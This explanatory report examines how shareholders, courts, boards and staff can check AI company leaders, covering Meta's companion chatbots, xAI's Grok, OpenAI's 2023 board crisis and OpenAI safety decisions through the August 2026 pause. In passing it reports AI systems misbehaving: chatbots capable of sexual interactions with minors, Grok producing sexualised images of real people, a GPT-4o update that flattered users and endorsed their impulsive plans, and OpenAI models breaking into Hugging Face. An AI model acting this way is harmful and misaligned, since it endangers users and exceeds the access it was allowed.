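Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote. In 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on one proposal for equal voting rights and another about the board's oversight of AI. The board opposed both, arguing in the second case that the whole board and its committees already oversee AI risks, and both failed. Meta's board opposed a proposal to end the company's dual-class structure and another to publish voting results separately for each class of share. Unlike the combined total, separate results would show how many ordinary shareholders disagreed with Zuckerberg.

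SpaceX has made it very difficult for shareholders to submit proposals. To propose anything other than a board nomination, a shareholder or group must have held at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet this requirement without soliciting him.

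The remaining route is the courts. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or officers on behalf of the company, and any damages go to the company. Even a small shareholder can bring one at Meta, a Delaware company. But Meta's charter limits the damages directors and officers may have to pay, as far as Delaware law permits, and the company covers many of their legal costs. Meta tells investors that these provisions may discourage them from suing. A suit over a dangerous product would also have to overcome the business judgement rule.

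Ann Lipton, a corporate law scholar interviewed for TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), said that until a few years ago Delaware's courts were increasingly scrutinising companies with a controlling shareholder. This partly offset founders' extra votes. Such scrutiny works best for deals in which the founder gains at the other shareholders' expense, such as selling the company something at an inflated price. It is poorly suited to decisions about a dangerous AI model, because most of the people the model might hurt are not shareholders.

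Shareholders face much greater obstacles at SpaceX, which is a Texas company. A 2025 Texas law allows a listed company to require that shareholders own as much as 3% of its shares, alone or as a group, before they can bring a derivative suit, and SpaceX adopted the full 3%. At the offering price this is again about $53 billion, which only a handful of the world's largest investors could raise. A shareholder who meets the threshold must prove that the director or officer breached a duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law, so even gross carelessness is not enough.

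SpaceX's bylaws also send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if another court refuses to transfer the case there. They rule out juries and class actions, in which many small investors sue together. Lipton concluded that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit". She may be too pessimistic, since SpaceX concedes that courts could strike down some of these rules. But a federal court has already upheld a similar ownership threshold in a case about another Texas company.

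State attorneys general can also sue a company for breaking consumer protection law, even if they own no shares, and their lawsuits can force the public release of internal documents. Much of the public evidence about Zuckerberg's role in a safety decision comes from such a lawsuit.

### Meta's chatbots and young users

According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), internal Meta documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions, although safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. AI companions are chatbots that play a character and can hold friendly or romantic conversations. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had obtained the documents for a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and sexual propositions on Facebook and Instagram.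 A court in the state made them public in January 2026.

The objections came from Meta's integrity and safety staff. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reports that, according to the state, they proposed restricting sexualised content, limiting romantic conversations with minors, or switching off some features for young users. The state alleges that these proposals were weakened or rejected after they reached the company's top executives, including Zuckerberg.

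Staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had resisted. By Engadget's account, the communications show that Zuckerberg rejected the controls but also opposed "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors.

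Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of the safety staff's case, that explicit conversations with children were unacceptable, while refusing a measure they thought necessary to prevent harm. The documents therefore don't portray him as indifferent to the danger. In its defence, Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and said that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

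The messages are better evidence than a former employee's memory, because staff wrote them at the time and had no obvious reason to write for a court. However, The Western Journal, a partisan outlet relaying the Reuters report, notes that the state's filing included messages from several employees but none from Zuckerberg. The evidence of his part in the decision therefore comes from what other people wrote, and employees sometimes invoke the chief executive's name to win an argument or misunderstand what he decided.

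The filing's harshest sentence, that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff", was written by the state's lawyers, who are trying to win a case. The messages partly support it. They are good evidence that safety staff objected and lost, and reasonable evidence that Zuckerberg made the decision. Proving an override in the strict sense would also require showing that the specific warnings reached him before he decided. The reported documents suggest that they did but don't quite prove it.

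The jury in the lawsuit found that Meta had violated consumer protection law, as Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported in April. It imposed a $375 million penalty. By August, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, a second phase of the case had added $567 million for young people's mental health and five years of court-supervised reforms, including rigorous age checks and stronger protections on teenagers' accounts.

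Meta had fought the proposed remedies, arguing that one of the state's demands would in practice force it either to close its services to everyone in New Mexico or to "comply with impossible obligations". San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta raises specter of shutting down service to New Mexico* quotes the filing.

Despite its size, the verdict may settle little about Zuckerberg's own role. The case covered Meta's treatment of children on its platforms in general, and a jury can find that a company misled consumers without deciding who overruled whom inside it. The money is also unlikely to change the balance of power at Meta. The two sums total $942 million, less than two days of the company's 2025 revenue. Zuckerberg bears about $127 million of that through his shares, and the remaining $815 million or so falls on shareholders who could not have outvoted him.

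The court's supervision may matter more. For five years, Meta must keep certain protections for young people in New Mexico, whether or not Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, agrees with them. No shareholder or director could have forced him to accept these protections.

### Grok and Musk's attention to safety

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. xAI later restricted the image feature. Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX at the time, though SpaceX did not yet own xAI.

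The images are strong evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, but not of an override, because they don't show what happened inside xAI beforehand. Safety staff may have asked for stricter limits and been overruled. The company may have released the feature without a proper review, which would be a bypass. Or the staff may have tested it and missed the problem. Telling these apart would require dated internal messages like those that came out in New Mexico.

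Musk's testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, offers some indirect evidence of his attitude to safety. His lawyers failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he admitted not knowing what "safety cards" are, although xAI issues these documents, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's lawyer also confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

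Musk made the admission himself, in court, which makes it more reliable than an unnamed colleague's account. He may not have recognised the term, since developers more often speak of system cards or model cards. If he was unfamiliar with the documents themselves, the problem at xAI may have been neglect more than overruling staff. A chief executive who doesn't follow the safety reports may never learn that his staff objected.

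Since SpaceX took over xAI, an employee whose safety objection Musk rejects can appeal only to a board that Musk chairs and whose members he can replace.

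## Why was OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman reversed in 2023?

OpenAI's board took Altman back because nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, and unlike Zuckerberg or Musk, he had no shareholder votes he could use to replace them. He still returned as chief executive five days after four directors dismissed him, and three of those four left the board.

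### A board without shareholders

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, a structure it has since changed. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and held a minority stake in the for-profit company, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on its members. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity.

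David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners and that one of its board's most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive (Bay City News, 2026). If the directors decide that the chief executive isn't advancing the mission, they may properly dismiss that person. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour. OpenAI's lawyer questioned his knowledge of AI, but mainly argued that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth about $200 billion. Neither point has much bearing on whether a board may dismiss its chief executive.

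OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner, who worked at a security research centre, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three independent directors made up a majority of the board.

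### The case that reached the directors

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened because several directors left the board in 2023.

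Sutskever then discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another, and he thought Altman should be fired. He did not send the memo to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

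Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati reportedly said that her concern was not primarily safety, and her complaints in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* are about management. She testified that Altman pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job, but said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Both may be telling the truth, since someone can discuss a dismissal at length and still oppose it. Either way, the directors were relying on a source who did not firmly support removing him.

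The independent directors also had their own complaints. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The directors' examples included disputed safety reviews of GPT-4 models, but Toner said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

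Toner's seat on the board was also in dispute. In October 2023 she published a paper that implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety and that, as Sutskever recalled, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed the possibility of her leaving with Altman and at one point supported it. DIY Haven's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. If so, Altman was misleading directors about one another in a dispute over who would supervise him.

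### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman on a video call with only a few minutes' notice. In a public statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board accused him of a lack of candour that was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman resigned from the company that day.

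By the end of the weekend, the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, though he didn't know which side had suggested it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, joined a call with the board. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were more supportive. Lopatto reported that Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors seem to have had no settled plan for running OpenAI without Altman, since they considered a merger so soon.

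OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Her position is defensible in principle, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might rightly let its company fail if the alternative were a disaster. Sutskever said he could imagine such a case, but that for him the answer at that moment was "definitely" no. Toner's reply was unlikely to win over executives whose help the board needed.

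Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, then moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman a new AI research group to lead. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

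The directors agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman, and he was back by Wednesday. As concessions to the directors, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair and the economist Larry Summers. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

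### Was the dismissal about safety?

In December 2023, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events surrounding Sam Altman's removal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the previous board had not dismissed Altman because of worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, or its finances. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, and found that the previous board's public statement had accurately given its reasons.

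The review also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors were allowed to dismiss him but not obliged to. These findings leave open whether he had been honest with them. OpenAI's board nevertheless expressed "full confidence" in Altman and gave him back his seat.

OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman. A finding that he had to go would have implied that the agreement that put them on the board was a mistake. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

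The former directors' testimony can be reconciled with the review. They described a chief executive whose reports they could no longer rely on, rather than a single dangerous product that had made them act, at a time when, in McCauley's words, the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A board in that position can't judge whether a release is safe, because most of what it knows about the release comes from the person it is supposed to check. The directors' concern was therefore relevant to safety even if no safety objection had triggered the dismissal. On this evidence, the case tested whether a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, and the dismissal was not a response to an override.

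### Altman's account and the 2026 trial

Much of this testimony became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. He sought $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026.

Musk's lawyers used the board crisis to attack Altman's honesty. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the lawyer said business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had "heard people say that". He also gave the jury a reason to distrust Musk, testifying that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself, through a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and to pass that control on to his children,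 according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

OpenAI's strongest answer to the accusations came from its lawyer's questioning of Sutskever before the trial, which showed that parts of his memo were hearsay but not that they were false. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo, because "it didn't occur to me". He admitted that he had only believed he knew Altman's position on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

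The witnesses have interests that could bias their accounts in different directions. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever's financial interest in OpenAI has grown since he left, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees. This gives him some reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman a little more credible. Toner and McCauley have reason to defend their decision to remove Altman.

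The agreement between these witnesses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati. Toner's and McCauley's accounts of an uninformed board are more valuable because they describe firsthand experience.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Altman misled his directors or whether they were right to remove him.

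### Why a lawful decision collapsed

The board could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but it couldn't make anyone work for that person. It needed the senior managers to keep working and most of the staff to accept the change, at least for a few weeks, and it lost the managers' support first.

The directors had always depended on executives for information. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed. When the directors decided that Altman was not doing so, they turned to two of his colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, who provided evidence the directors could not have collected themselves. The case against Altman therefore rested on two people who both wanted him back within days of his removal. After that, no prominent insider was left to tell the staff that the board was right.

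The directors told employees that Altman had lacked candour, but not what he had said, to whom, or why it mattered. Murati pressed the board for a fuller justification. The directors had 52 pages of material but would have found it hard to use, because publishing the screenshots would probably have exposed Murati as their source, and nobody had checked the secondhand claims. They may also have seen no need to say more. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

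McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them "There's been an evil coup". Many employees therefore had to choose between a vague accusation from directors they rarely saw and an alarming story from two founders they worked with.

Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They held a stake in OpenAI, which was preparing a share sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk, and employees who expected to sell shares could lose a great deal if OpenAI fell apart. It is unknown how many people signed the letter for this reason. Sutskever, who also held a stake, testified that he was not concerned about losing it.

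Microsoft's offer then made the threat to resign believable, because employees could leave together without much fear of unemployment. Resigning in protest is normally risky, particularly for people with mortgages or employer-sponsored visas, but Altman told staff afterwards that Microsoft's leaders had been "ready to welcome all of us".

The offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding firm. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have kept OpenAI's name and legal control of the company, but few of the people who built its models. Altman could have continued much the same research inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no power over him, so even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in.

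Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's policy research and its preparations for AGI, reasoned similarly and signed the letter despite her worries about safety. According to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms, she told the jury that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. She feared that its employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so she had no obvious reason to offer an explanation that helped Altman.

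Her testimony suggests that the 745 signatures overstate Altman's support. Some people signed because they trusted him, and others because they expected everyone else to leave. Each new signature made a mass departure more likely, which gave the remaining employees another reason to sign. Sutskever also said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. His signature hardly implied trust in Altman, since at the trial he stood by his role in the dismissal, as AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026) reported.

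Campbell had signed in support of this outcome, but she testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### Could a better board have held out?

One reading of the case is that no board, whatever its legal power, could have kept Altman out once the staff, the executives and the company's largest investor, Microsoft, had turned against it. About 97% of employees signed the letter. OpenAI's structure gave investors no vote, but it could not stop Microsoft from offering to hire the staff. On this view, a more skilful board would still have faced that offer and the threatened share sale, and it would still have needed employees who could easily find work elsewhere.

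The other explanation is that these particular directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on an "abridged timeframe" and did not warn important partners, make a full inquiry or hear Altman's reply. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His memo had suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing with the directors whether to do so. The directors also appointed an interim chief executive who did not support the dismissal, and had to replace her two days later.

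The directors had one good reason to act quickly. A careful inquiry would have involved interviewing people who reported to Altman, and one of them might have told him. Sutskever feared that Altman would then stop the process. The dispute over Toner's seat suggests that the four directors could also have lost their majority on the six-member board by waiting. They would have lost it if one of them had changed their mind or if someone loyal to Altman had replaced Toner.

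But secrecy can't explain what happened after Friday's announcement. From then on Altman knew everything that mattered, and the board could have given the staff two or three examples the directors had witnessed themselves. Toner, for example, could have described how she learned of ChatGPT's release, which would not have exposed Murati or relied on hearsay. The directors could also have secured a successor's agreement before the vote, although each extra person they approached would have increased the risk of a leak.

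The evidence that the board handled the dismissal badly is stronger than the evidence that no board could have succeeded, because it comes from the review and from a director who voted for the dismissal. The second claim depends on how employees would have reacted to a well-explained decision, which nobody tested. The employees who signed the letter had heard almost no case against Altman, and Campbell's reasons suggest that a credible successor might have kept some of them from signing. A better-prepared board could have succeeded, though its chances would probably not have been good while Microsoft's offer stood.

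To prepare better, the directors would also have had to win over some senior executives before the vote. But directors who depend on that support give the chief executive's subordinates something close to a veto over the dismissal.

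## When has OpenAI gone ahead despite internal safety objections?

The clearest case of OpenAI releasing something despite a warning is a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, and the company has admitted that releasing it was a mistake. In other cases, a partner skipped a review, safety staff had too little time or computing power, or OpenAI broke up a safety team when no particular launch was at stake. No public evidence proves that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, released a model over a safety objection he had received. OpenAI has also stopped work on safety grounds, most notably in August 2026.

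### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without a required safety review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the DSB's procedures in 2021 and agreed that a model reaching certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. The DSB did review GPT-4, but the test in India went ahead without its approval.

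Microsoft decided to test GPT-4 in India. OpenAI advised against the test, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying an investigation by the New Yorker. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but confirmed it after the New Yorker published its findings in 2026.

Microsoft's test of its Bing search chatbot in India also seems to have gone badly. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described evidence that the chatbot was already misbehaving there months before its Western launch. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before that launch.

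Altman has been criticized for not telling OpenAI's directors about the Indian test. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of how Tasha McCauley, then a director, found out. As she left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

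Microsoft clearly bypassed the DSB. The claim that Altman kept this from his directors is plausible but unproven, because none of these accounts establishes that he knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of the test when it happened, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. At least one employee knew by the time of the meeting, so Altman probably did too.

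### What the DSB had approved

A second complaint about GPT-4 is that Altman allegedly told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, when it had approved only one. Helen Toner, another director, later learned of the discrepancy, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

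Fortune (2024) quotes Toner's later, broader accusation that Altman several times gave the board "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes". The DSB's records could settle the point about the three enhancements, but they are not public. Even if Toner is right, Altman may have been careless rather than dishonest. Her account also doesn't show that OpenAI released the two unapproved enhancements, so it is evidence of misinforming the board rather than of an override.

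The third dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Since the DSB's reviews depended on capability thresholds, people could reasonably disagree about whether a revised model needed a review. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the DSB. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

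Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive whose view Altman had cited, and sent the model to the DSB anyway, according to AI Directory. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, Bay City News reported. Molo's expert witness, David Schizer, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true and had no knowledge of the facts himself.

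Murati's version is more credible than Molo's, because she took part in the decision and he was arguing a case. Ilya Sutskever's memo to the directors adds little to her account, since he relied on Murati on this point too. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

Altman may have misunderstood what Kwon thought. If he did mislead Murati, he was trying to bypass the review, and the attempt failed because she checked his claim. She could stop it without a veto because she had the authority to ask for a review and was willing to doubt her boss.

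### A week to test GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it already had a safety policy, the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the framework's tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

The framework required tests before release and allowed release only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, but it did not specify how long the testing had to take. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people, but a member of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed much of their account. This person said the team completed the tests in one week and conceded that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

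OpenAI published its full safety assessment in August, three months after the launch, and rated the model's overall risk as medium. On that rating, the release complied with the framework. The party invitation suggests that the leaders had decided to launch before they had any results, but it doesn't show that anyone gave them a reason to stop. OpenAI rushed the testing, which can prevent objections because testers with a week may miss problems they would find in a month.

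OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is better evidence of an override. The updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company wrote that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

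OpenAI admits that it weighed the testers' warning and went ahead, but it did not say who made the decision or whether Altman took part. The testers had not identified the danger precisely, and a vague concern is easy to override when the numbers are favourable.

### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to find ways for people to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. The company publicly promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date". The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, said the promise could be worth more than $1 billion.

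Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that the team actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of that compute was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two percentages are shares of different totals. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the promise, which entitled the team to 20. If the company's total doubled to 200, those 20 units would be 10% of it. For them to be as little as 2%, the total would have had to grow tenfold while the team existed, which was less than a year.

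OpenAI's announcement also spread the promise over four years. If the team was due only five units in the first year, and the company's total doubled from 100 units to 200, the team's share would be 2.5%. Staff reported a share not far below that, so on this reading OpenAI came close to keeping its promise.

Murati's reported response to a complaint from Leike counts against this defence. She told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the rest of the compute had been coming, she could have said so. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

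The reports don't establish who set the team's allocation. They describe an executive rejecting an objection from Leike, a safety leader, but he was asking for resources, not for OpenAI to stop a launch. If the staff's figures are right, this is the clearest case of a company denying safety staff the means to do their work.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He accused OpenAI of letting safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Sutskever left the same month but gave a different reason, testifying that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. OpenAI dissolved the team they had led.

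In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This was one person's estimate, and some of them may have left for reasons other than safety objections.

Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Its members were particularly worried that a few companies would control too much of the world's AI capability. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that OpenAI let them look for other jobs in the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. According to Bay City News, she thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that kind of work.

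She did not testify that the team had opposed a release. Unless such an objection is found, the closure counts as a reorganisation, although it removed people whose job was to raise concerns that product teams might prefer to deal with later.

### Adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

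OpenAI had chosen a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing, which it says includes psychology professors and public health specialists. When the company briefed the council in January 2026 on its progress with the feature, known as adult mode, the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the protections. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

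OpenAI's test results supported the second argument. Its age-estimation system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of minors using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so the system could have treated 12 million of them as adults.

The council could only advise, and the Preparedness Framework did not apply because it covers catastrophes rather than harm to individual users' mental health. OpenAI at first kept the feature in its plans. Responding to the reports, a spokesperson said the feature would produce smut rather than pornography and would not generate explicit images, audio or video.

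OpenAI then shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, after two delays. TNW's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from employees, investors and advisors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company now wanted to wait for long-term research.

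Altman can't have overruled the council in October, because it had not yet given its opinion. OpenAI came close to overruling its advisers between January and March, when it kept preparing the feature despite knowing that they all opposed it. But OpenAI never launched the feature, so the advisers got what they wanted without a veto. Their influence is hard to judge, because investors also objected and OpenAI depended on the investors' money.

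### Where the Preparedness team's work went

OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the catastrophic-risk tests that the company's framework requires. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

The two sides agree on much of what happened. Different senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI told TNW that its research leaders in these areas and in self-improving AI report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying self-improving AI. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a team still exists when its work is divided this way.

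Other senior people left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining. The company was preparing to go public at the time, and Altman was telling staff to drop side projects.

TNW gives a reasonable argument for the new arrangement. A central safety team can end up just filing warnings away, while specialists working beside engineers may notice problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. The danger is that these specialists now work in the teams trying to finish the product, where a manager who wants to launch on time may also decide how a tester spends the week.

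TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and its account mentions no safety objection that the change was meant to override. On this evidence, OpenAI reorganised its safety work without overruling the people doing it or cutting their resources. Internal messages or evidence of a cut in the testers' budget could change that judgement.

### Who ordered the pause in August 2026?

OpenAI has not said who ordered its best-known safety pause, which halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest training run for longer. OpenAI signed its account as a company and used "we" throughout, and TNW noted that it had not named the decision-maker.

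OpenAI began restricting work before it had given a Critical rating to Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, although the pause is often linked to that rating. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped all work in its research clusters that involved frontier models running code or using tools with internet access. On 7 August, it said only that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" for Astra, according to a news report on the website of U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

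The decision seems to have come from OpenAI rather than the government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

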